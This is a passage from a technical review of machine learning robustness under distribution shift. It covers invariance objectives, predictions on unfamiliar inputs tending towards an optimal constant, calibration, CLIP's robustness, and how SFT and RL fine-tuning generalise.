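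No method was best for every kind of shift. When the attribute was a shortcut, training an image generator to change the attribute and adding the altered images to the training data worked best. When some values of the attribute were rare, pretraining on ImageNet helped most. When values were missing, pretraining and simple random alterations of the images did best overall, though pretraining was not the best choice on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Methods designed for domain generalisation, including IRM and CORAL, improved results on some datasets but were rarely much better than altering the images. DANN was the most successful of these methods. It trains the features so that a second network cannot predict which domain an image came from.

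The choice of label also mattered. In a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the label was colour, but not to unseen colours when the label was shape.

In both DomainBed and the study by Wiles and colleagues, changing only the objective rarely produced a large improvement. Wiles and colleagues conclude that there has been progress over ERM, which seems to contradict DomainBed, but most of their gains came from pretraining and from altering the training images, both of which DomainBed's ERM networks already had.

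### Whether the benchmarks suit the methods

Defenders of invariance objectives can reply that these benchmarks do not test what the methods are for. In all the DomainBed datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label an image should have. For example, a dog is labeled "dog" whether it is drawn or photographed. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expected ERM to do well when people label images by looking at them, because the relation between image and label is nearly fixed. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from another source, such as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

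The small number of domains is another problem. PACS has four, which leaves three for training when one is held out. With three training domains, the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues guarantees that IRM will ignore the environmental features only if there are at most two of them, even with linear models. PACS is therefore a weak test of the invariance principle, though it is a fair test for anyone with data from only three sources.

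Selecting models on the training domains also puts these methods at a disadvantage. On Colored MNIST, IRM's training accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's because IRM ignores colour, so selecting by accuracy on the training environments would favour ERM. Holding out one of the two training environments for validation would not help either, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both.

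The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), in which Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested IRM on text with environments built to expose the shortcut. They trained only a linear classifier on the fixed features of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. In some experiments, they inserted words that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other, but in none of the test texts. In others, they linked the inserted words to the label through a hidden third factor, or selected texts so that an existing feature correlated with the label. The table gives test accuracy with ERM and then with IRM.

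| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that depend on the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of texts | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, although it lost 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. Its advantage generally grew as the shortcut's strength differed more between the environments. When the shortcut is equally strong in every environment, IRM cannot detect it and does the same as ERM.

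Grunenwald and colleagues also used a natural correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in testing. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average test accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gain was largest for similar professions, which are hard to tell apart without gender. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM only raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still below chance.

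Shortcuts that carry meaning were harder to remove. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points. With λ = 10, IRM reduced the drop to 14.6 points, and its overall test accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for ERM. With λ = 100, the drop was only 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%.

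A fixed language model with a linear classifier cannot easily fit every training label, so this design avoids one of IRM's main weaknesses. The results may not carry over to large language models when all their parameters are trained. Building the environments also required knowing the shortcut. Someone who knows it could often label the groups and use group DRO or balanced subsampling instead, and Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with either. IRM would be most useful where the data sources already differ in how well a shortcut predicts the label, because nobody would then need to know what the shortcut is. The evidence for that case is weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of sentence pairs in which IRM helped when the researchers built environments around a known bias, but helped little when they used the text's natural genres as environments.

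## How the loss shapes predictions on unfamiliar inputs

The objectives in the previous section aim to keep a model accurate after a shift. Some inputs are so unlike the training data that no model is likely to be accurate on them, but the model's predictions still matter because a confident wrong diagnosis can do more harm than an uncertain one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards a single value that depends on the training loss.

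### The best prediction without an input

That value is close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction c that minimises the average training loss when the model has to ignore the input:

c* = argmin over c of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

For cross-entropy, c is a list of class probabilities q₁, …, q_K. If class k makes up a share πₖ of the training labels, the average loss is −Σ πₖ log qₖ. This is also the expected loss at an input whose true class probabilities are πₖ. Because cross-entropy is strictly proper, the minimum is at qₖ = πₖ, so the optimal constant is the list of class frequencies. The same argument applies to every other strictly proper loss, including squared error on the probabilities.

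Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, and the constant prediction that minimizes it gives the most common class a probability of 1. A model whose predictions moved towards this constant on unfamiliar inputs would become more certain.

For squared error on a quantity, the slope of the average loss is −(2/n) Σ(yᵢ − c), which is zero when c is the mean label. With a Gaussian likelihood, the network predicts both a mean μ and a variance v, and the loss is

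log v + (y − μ)²/v

The best constant μ is again the mean label, and the best constant v is the variance of the labels, S. This is because the slope of the average loss in v is 1/v − S/v², which is zero at v = S. For example, if the training set contains people aged 20, 30, 40 and 70, the best constant prediction has a mean of 40 and a variance of 350, or a standard deviation of about 19 years. A good model would predict a much smaller variance for a familiar face.

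### Tests on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, using cross-entropy loss for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and the Gaussian likelihood for predicting quantities. The shifted test data included corrupted photographs, sketches, new subtypes of familiar classes, skin images from other countries, and Amazon reviews by other customers. The image models were convolutional networks, and the review model was DistilBERT, a transformer.

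A simple classifier, trained to tell the training data from a test set, measured how different the two were. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For images, the classifier used features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

They then measured how far the networks' outputs were from the optimal constant. For squared error this was the mean squared difference, and for the other two losses it was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under all three losses, outputs were generally closer to the constant on test sets with higher scores.

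The Gaussian results are the most informative. With balanced classes, a cross-entropy network approaches equal probabilities whenever its logits shrink towards zero, so smaller outputs alone could explain the pattern in those networks. But the Gaussian networks predicted higher variance as the shift grew, as expected if they were approaching the constant prediction.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only one kind of image from the training data would get a high score, even though the network would probably classify it well. The Amazon result is weaker than the others because they kept only misclassified reviews in the shifted test set to strengthen the shift. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself bring the average output closer to the constant.

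### Why the constant takes over

Each layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias that does not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues found that trained weights respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, and that the features of training inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so Wφ is smaller. The effect grows from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on the biases. When they computed the last layers' output from the biases alone, it was close to the optimal constant, the single output that minimizes the average training loss.

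Suppose 75% of the training examples are positive, and the last layer's bias is ln 3, or 1.1. If the features of a familiar negative example contribute −6 to the score, the network predicts a 0.007 probability that it is positive. If the features of an unfamiliar input contribute only −0.6, the probability rises to 0.62. If they contribute nothing, it is 0.75, the share of positive examples in the training data.

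Bias terms seem to drive networks towards the optimal constant output at the start of training. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found this effect in both linear and convolutional networks.

Kang and colleagues also proved a partial result for deep networks trained on an exponential loss. In the deepest and widest of these networks, each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction, so features that miss this direction in any layer lead to a small output. The theorem does not show that the features of unfamiliar inputs miss this direction. The network's final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples with the smallest margin. It reflects the class frequencies only if those few examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

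The pattern failed in two of their experiments. In one, adversarial inputs (handwritten digits altered to raise the classifier's loss) produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and outputs farther from the constant. In the other, a network predicted age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The noise raised the predicted ages, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

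In both cases, the altered input probably still contained something the network had learned to respond to. The same is true of inputs that trigger shortcuts. For example, a photograph of a waterbird on land combines a familiar bird with a familiar background, so there is little reason to expect its features to shrink. The tendency of predictions to move towards the constant is therefore unlikely to prevent the shortcut failures described earlier.

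### Abstaining by default

If a network falls back on predicting a constant for unfamiliar inputs, people can choose the loss so that this constant leads to a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model could classify an image or abstain. The model received a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of every option, and chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

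With ten balanced classes, any fixed class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The optimal constant is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that outputs these values abstains. On familiar images, choosing a class that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is better than abstaining if p is above 0.8.

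On four image datasets, Kang and colleagues compared this reward model with an ordinary cross-entropy classifier that always chose the most probable class. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but as the shift grew, the reward model abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the classifier. As an upper bound, they calibrated a third model's probabilities on the shifted data and had it abstain when its confidence fell below the best threshold for these rewards. The reward model came much closer to this bound than the ordinary classifier did.

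The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline because it had no way to abstain. Its constant prediction is a probability of 0.1 for each class, so a rule to abstain when its highest probability is below 0.8 would also make it abstain whenever it predicts that constant. Much of the gain may therefore come simply from taking the rewards into account. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones, and that they wanted to show how the constant affects decisions.

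The default is also cautious only if no class is too common. If 95% of the patients in a training set are healthy, the constant reward for predicting "healthy" is 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75, which is higher than the reward for abstaining. A model that fell back on the constant would call patients healthy when their scans were unlike anything in its training data.

Similar rewards can teach language models to say "I don't know", usually through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, abstaining is best when the chance of being right is below 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested different penalties for wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Before training with these penalties, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or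 2.34, always answering would have earned the same as never answering.

At four-fifths of that penalty, the trained model abstained on only 3% of new problems. At 1.25 times the penalty, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy had risen enough during training to make answering worthwhile. At four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight attempts, so it had learned to abstain regardless of the problem. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The new problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the penalty is hard to set even without a distribution shift.

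### Networks that diverge

In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues argued that some networks do the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found. Rocha's team trained three kinds of small network to predict x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, none of them approached the optimal constant, which is about 3 if the training inputs are spread evenly.

A network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, continues in a straight line from the edge of the data. If its slope there is 6, it predicts 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in transformers, predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

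Rocha and colleagues accept the earlier finding for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. They restrict their claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. Classifiers cannot diverge in this way because a probability cannot exceed 1. Rocha and colleagues also argue that convergence can be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible average raises less suspicion than an absurdly large number.

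Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that very wide networks trained with squared error can make predictions that grow without limit on some training sets if they have no layer normalisation. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the prediction averaged over random initialisations stays bounded for every input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values doesn't change the result.

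In another experiment, ordinary networks were trained to predict a measure of structural similarity on small proteins, then tested on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance in this measure, compared with 31% for a network without it. On small proteins, all the networks explained 58% to 60%. All of them used the same loss, so the improvement came from the architecture.

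A bounded prediction may still be far from the optimal constant. Kang and colleagues found that features shrank in image networks both with and without normalisation, which suggests that high-dimensional inputs can be enough to cause the shrinkage.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that outputs the class frequencies regardless of the input is right 10% of the time when there are ten balanced classes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a similar result for a type of model pretrained on tables of data. Under the paper's assumptions, the model makes the same prediction for all inputs very far from the data, so its accuracy on those inputs equals the share of them that belong to the predicted class.

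Low confidence can still warn people that an input is unfamiliar, but recognising an unfamiliar input is a different ability from classifying it correctly. A network that confidently labels every sketch of a dog "dog" classifies the sketches perfectly but fails to recognise that they are unusual. Changing the loss can also affect one ability without affecting the other. On CIFAR-100, Genç and colleagues found that networks trained with triplet loss and cross-entropy were equally good at recognising images very different from the training data, both with an AUROC of 80.5%, but their accuracy on familiar classes was 69.0% with triplet loss and 77.1% with cross-entropy.

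In April 2026, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, compared six losses on recognition. One was their own, which divides the probability of an example's correct class by the sum of the probabilities that the model gives that class across the whole batch B:

−log [ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(yᵢ|xⱼ) ], where j runs over the examples in B

Another loss, generalised cross-entropy, lies between cross-entropy and absolute error. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures of other classes, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC from ranking the images by the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities, with the standard deviation over five training runs in brackets.

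| Training loss | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative cross-entropy | 87.2% (0.1) | 94.9% (1.3) |
| Squared error on the probabilities | 86.8% (0.2) | 93.8% (0.5) |
| Absolute error | 86.2% (0.2) | 91.6% (1.0) |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 86.6% (0.6) | 90.4% (2.1) |
| Cross-entropy | 86.2% (0.5) | 88.4% (3.4) |
| Focal loss | 86.4% (0.6) | 87.6% (3.2) |

On similar images, the losses score within about a point of each other. On house numbers, they differ by more than 7 points, partly because cross-entropy made confident predictions on these images in some runs. The new loss did best on both, but it beat squared error on house numbers by one point, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

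The optimal constant does not explain this ranking. Cross-entropy and squared error on the probabilities have the same optimal constant, a tenth for each class, but differ by more than 5 points on house numbers. Generative cross-entropy has no single optimal constant, because if the model gives every input the same probabilities, they cancel in the fraction and the loss is the logarithm of the batch size, whatever those probabilities are. How quickly a network loses confidence must therefore depend on more than the constant it would eventually predict.

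Other details of training also affect how well networks detect unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to be better at detection (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose (−0.08). Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of images, which makes the outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The size of the decline depended on the detection method, and some methods showed hardly any.

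### Calibration after a shift

Even when the classes stay the same, a shift can make predicted probabilities unreliable. If accuracy falls faster than confidence, the network becomes overconfident. Confidence falls as predictions move towards the optimal constant, but Kang and colleagues did not measure whether it falls enough to match accuracy.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares training losses on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and regions. The losses are cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation (which adds a penalty for confident predictions), and a combination of the last two. The researchers kept the strength of smoothing and regularisation the same for every task because nobody can tune a loss on a shift that has not happened yet.

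For networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest expected calibration error after the shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, its calibration error was half that of cross-entropy. The combination made the probabilities more reliable, but accuracy was similar for all the losses. Neither method was as consistent alone.

These differences largely disappeared when Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the probabilities after training, for example by rescaling the logits as Kornblith and colleagues had done on ordinary ImageNet images. After this correction, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, even under distribution shift.

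The choice of images used to fit the correction mattered more than the training loss. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, which were unrelated to any of the tasks. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well for most methods and datasets. Adding textures gave the best calibration after the shift on every task, even for mammograms and tissue slides, but sometimes made calibration on familiar data considerably worse.

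It is hard to reduce a network's overconfidence after a shift without making it underconfident on familiar images. Suppose its average confidence is 90% on both familiar and shifted images, but its accuracy is 90% on the familiar ones and 70% on the shifted ones. Lowering its confidence to 80% everywhere reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy on shifted images from 20 points to 10, but creates a 10-point gap on familiar images. To avoid this, the network has to lower its confidence only on the shifted images, which requires distinguishing them from familiar ones.

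## Objective or training data: the robustness of large pretrained models

Most of the experiments so far changed the training objective and kept the data the same. The largest gains in robustness on photographs came from models trained with both a different objective and different data. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned from captions instead of class labels, with a different loss and about 300 times as many images as ImageNet. The effects of objective and data are also hard to separate in language models, because reinforcement learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in both its objective and the text the model learns from.

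### CLIP's contrastive loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. One network turns each image into a vector and another does the same for each text. Both vectors have length 1, so their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. For image i and text j in a batch of N pairs, the score is

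sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ/τ

where uᵢ is the image vector, vⱼ the text vector and τ a temperature that the model also learns. The loss is

−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log(e^(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ)) + log(e^(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(sⱼᵢ)) ]

The first term is the cross-entropy for picking the right text for image i from all the texts in the batch. The second is the cross-entropy for picking the right image for text i. This contrastive loss is therefore a form of cross-entropy, but the "classes" are the texts or images in the batch, so they change at every step.

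Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes the task hard. Suppose the right text has a cosine of 0.3 with the image, every other text has a cosine of 0.2, and τ is 0.01, the lowest value they allowed. The right text would get a probability above 0.9999 if there were one wrong text, but 0.40 with 32,767 wrong ones.

They chose this loss for its speed. Their first model tried to predict the exact words of each caption, and it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a model that ignored word order. Switching that simpler model to the contrastive loss made it another four times faster.

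CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest phrase. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The similarity scores have the same form as those in the cosine softmax loss from the earlier ImageNet comparison, except that the text network computes the class vectors.

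The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about the same as a standard ResNet. But on seven sets of naturally shifted images, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%. Their effective robustness (accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) was much higher than that of any earlier model. Even on ImageNet-V2, where ordinary networks lose about 12 points, CLIP lost about 6.

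Copies of test images in the training data do not explain this. Radford and colleagues searched 35 datasets for near-duplicates and found a median overlap of 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But with this search they did not test the broader worry that web images already include many sketches and paintings like those in the test sets.

### The same images with different losses

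Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive loss. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had shown that training on random fractions of ImageNet lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

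To separate the effect of the loss from that of the images, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet training images, which let them train a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures. In another version, the CLIP model's captions contained only the class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a duck", so both models had the same information.

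| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, Flickr captions | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Contrastive, class names as captions | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Classification, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Classification, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Classification, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

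On ImageNet, the accuracy of the model trained on Flickr captions falls between those of the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images. It also falls between them on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, but is lower than both on sketches and higher than both on ObjectNet. With class names as captions, the contrastive model is slightly more accurate than the classifier trained on all the images on ImageNet, but 4 points worse on ImageNet-R and 3 points worse on sketches. The two kinds of model also differed in optimiser and training time, so these gaps may not come from the loss. Still, nothing here suggests that the contrastive loss makes a network more robust.

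Starting from the text network of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to as much as 38.3% but did not increase effective robustness. Changing the phrases at test time did not help either. Some phrases appeared to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

Fang and colleagues then used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They tried to match that robustness using almost no language. They took a network trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns to match two altered versions of the same image, and fine-tuned it with cross-entropy on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting network had similar effective robustness to CLIP. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8%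 on shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

This experiment shows that robustness doesn't require language, but it can't show whether the loss matters, because SimCLR's loss is also contrastive. Other contrastive networks, pretrained only on ImageNet, had little or no effective robustness. Together, the two results suggest that the images matter and the contrastive loss does not. Fang and colleagues also trained a network on YFCC with cross-entropy alone, which would have tested this more directly, but they had so few labelled images that its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison.

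One result suggests that the objective does matter. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, had more effective robustness than the contrastive networks pretrained on ImageNet, and Fang and colleagues could not explain why. Masked autoencoders were still far less robust than CLIP.

### Cross-entropy with less data

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, came closer to making the missing comparison. They limited the task to 100 ImageNet classes and collected images of those classes from four sources, including YFCC and another web collection. Each image had both a caption and a class label, though a program assigned the labels for the web images. They also checked more than 50,000 new images by hand to balance the classes.

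A ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on 2.4 million of these images was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. Feuer and colleagues trained both kinds of model on their own data. The two were about equally accurate with small training sets, but the cross-entropy models were more robust when the training sets were at least four times larger.

This result shows that neither captions nor a contrastive loss is necessary for this level of robustness. It does not show that the contrastive loss is 170 times less efficient, because the 2.4 million images were chosen to show the 100 classes in the test, while CLIP's images cover far more subjects and CLIP can classify any of them. Feuer and colleagues also measured robustness mainly as average accuracy on shifted images, which rises with ordinary accuracy.

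They also cite a study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models trained on images and captions transferred better to new tasks than models trained with SimCLR on images alone, provided there was enough pretraining data and the captions described the images consistently. Captions may therefore improve features for new tasks even if they add nothing to robustness on familiar classes.

### What pretraining can repair

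If the training images are responsible for CLIP's robustness, pretraining on varied images should help other models too, but it helps only with some shifts. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 models pretrained elsewhere and fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 trained only on ImageNet. Some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, none had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image–text pairs.

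They explain the difference with a theorem about logistic regression. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs vary only in some directions, and the training loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from the initial weights w₀ then ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to all the training inputs)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data.

In the earlier example, two features always agree, so every input is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If the label instead matches them only 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when w₁ + w₂ = ln 9, or about 2.2. Starting from (0, 0), training ends at (1.1, 1.1). Starting from (2, 0), where pretraining might have left the weights, it ends at (2.1, 0.1). Both models make the same predictions on the training inputs. For the new input (1, −1), the first gives a score of 0, while the second gives a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88 for the label +1.

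Each gradient step adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so it never changes w₁ − w₂, whether the loss is cross-entropy or squared error. Weight decay would change this difference, because it shrinks both weights and gradually erases what pretraining contributed.

The theorem implies that pretraining can change predictions on unfamiliar kinds of input, but cannot correct a bias among familiar ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with altered ImageNet images. Pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness when a colour tint matched the label in training but not in testing, or when the class frequencies changed. Pretraining helped considerably when the test images had tints absent from training, or when they were upside down. It also helped more on sketches and renditions that a classifier could easily tell apart from ImageNet photographs.

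Rare inputs fall between these two cases. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining helped most when some values of an attribute were rare in training, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained language models learn more from the few exceptions to a shortcut. Both findings are consistent with the theorem because it describes a linear model that minimizes its loss, while a real network with few examples of a group may have to extrapolate even within that group.

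Pretraining and methods for removing bias can therefore complement each other. On the FMoW satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined a pretrained CLIP network with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups. Each method alone improved effective robustness in the worst region, and the combination improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images.

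In another experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair using only 64 images. Half were CelebA photographs of women, and the other half were copies edited to change blond hair to non-blond or the reverse. The resulting model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, even though the small set contained no men. Networks without pretraining needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy.

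### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, so their 1.8-point maximum is compatible with CLIP's larger advantage on ImageNet-V2. Radford and colleagues had already found that CLIP lost much of its robustness when they kept its image network fixed and fitted a logistic regression to the network's features using ImageNet labels.

| Test images | Change in accuracy, in points |
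|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 also rose, but average accuracy over the seven shifted sets fell slightly. A model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet ought to do much better on shifted images than one with 76.2%, so almost all of the effective robustness was gone.

The features did not change in this experiment, so damage to them cannot be the reason. More likely, the new classifier learned correlations that hold in ImageNet and fail elsewhere, though Radford and colleagues say they do not know. Even when trained on only 16 labelled ImageNet images per class, the new classifier was less robust than the zero-shot one, though equally accurate on ImageNet.

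Fine-tuning the whole network also risks distorting the pretrained features, because a new last layer usually starts with random weights and its first errors push the features in arbitrary directions. Training the last layer first and then the rest avoids this, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that it can improve robustness. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost steadily throughout fine-tuning, so stopping earlier would preserve more of it but sacrifice some ordinary accuracy.

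Another option is to keep the original loss. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Goyal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP with its contrastive loss, using phrases with the class names as captions. Accuracy on both familiar and shifted data was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues had used almost the same loss to train networks from scratch and found no gain in robustness, so the benefit in fine-tuning probably depends on matching the way the model was pretrained. According to Feuer and colleagues, several other methods have also narrowed but not fully closed the gap between fine-tuned and zero-shot models.

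### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Language models usually go through a second stage of training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. If π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, x the question and y the example answer, the loss is cross-entropy summed over the tokens (words or parts of words):

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

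In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Training raises the expected score by following the gradient

E_(y∼π)[ A(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here A measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same question. If A were 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, each RL step would be the same as an SFT step on the model's own correct answers. RL therefore differs from SFT in two ways: the model writes its own training text, and wrong answers can have negative weight.

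*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images. One task was a card game in which the model must combine four card values into an expression equal to 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In testing, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was navigating city streets, where the model's actions used compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "slightly left" in testing.

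Both methods started from the same model, which had already undergone some SFT, and used the same amount of further compute. The table gives the success rate for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation. The last row instead gives the share of 18 test routes that the model completed.

| Task and shift | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
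| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Cards as images, red instead of black suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from text, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Navigation from images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved performance after every shift, while SFT reduced it. But the two methods learned from different text. SFT used single expert answers, while RL let the model try again after feedback from a program on what was wrong. This feedback mattered, since RL with up to ten attempts per problem improved performance on the card game under the new values by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points with one attempt and the same compute.

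Chu and colleagues tried to rule out the data as the cause by running SFT on imperfect attempts that included errors and feedback. Performance under the new card values still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself was the cause. However, face cards still counted as 10 throughout this data, so it contained no examples of the rule changing.

RL never improved the model without any initial SFT, because the model's answers were too disorganised. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule.

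### Instructions that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse under SFT and traced it to the prompts. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In testing, the prompt might define 1 as up and 2 as down.

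At the start of training, the models usually followed such new instructions, but they soon stopped. When Lin and colleagues presented the new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones, the models did about as well as on ordinary problems. They could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied.

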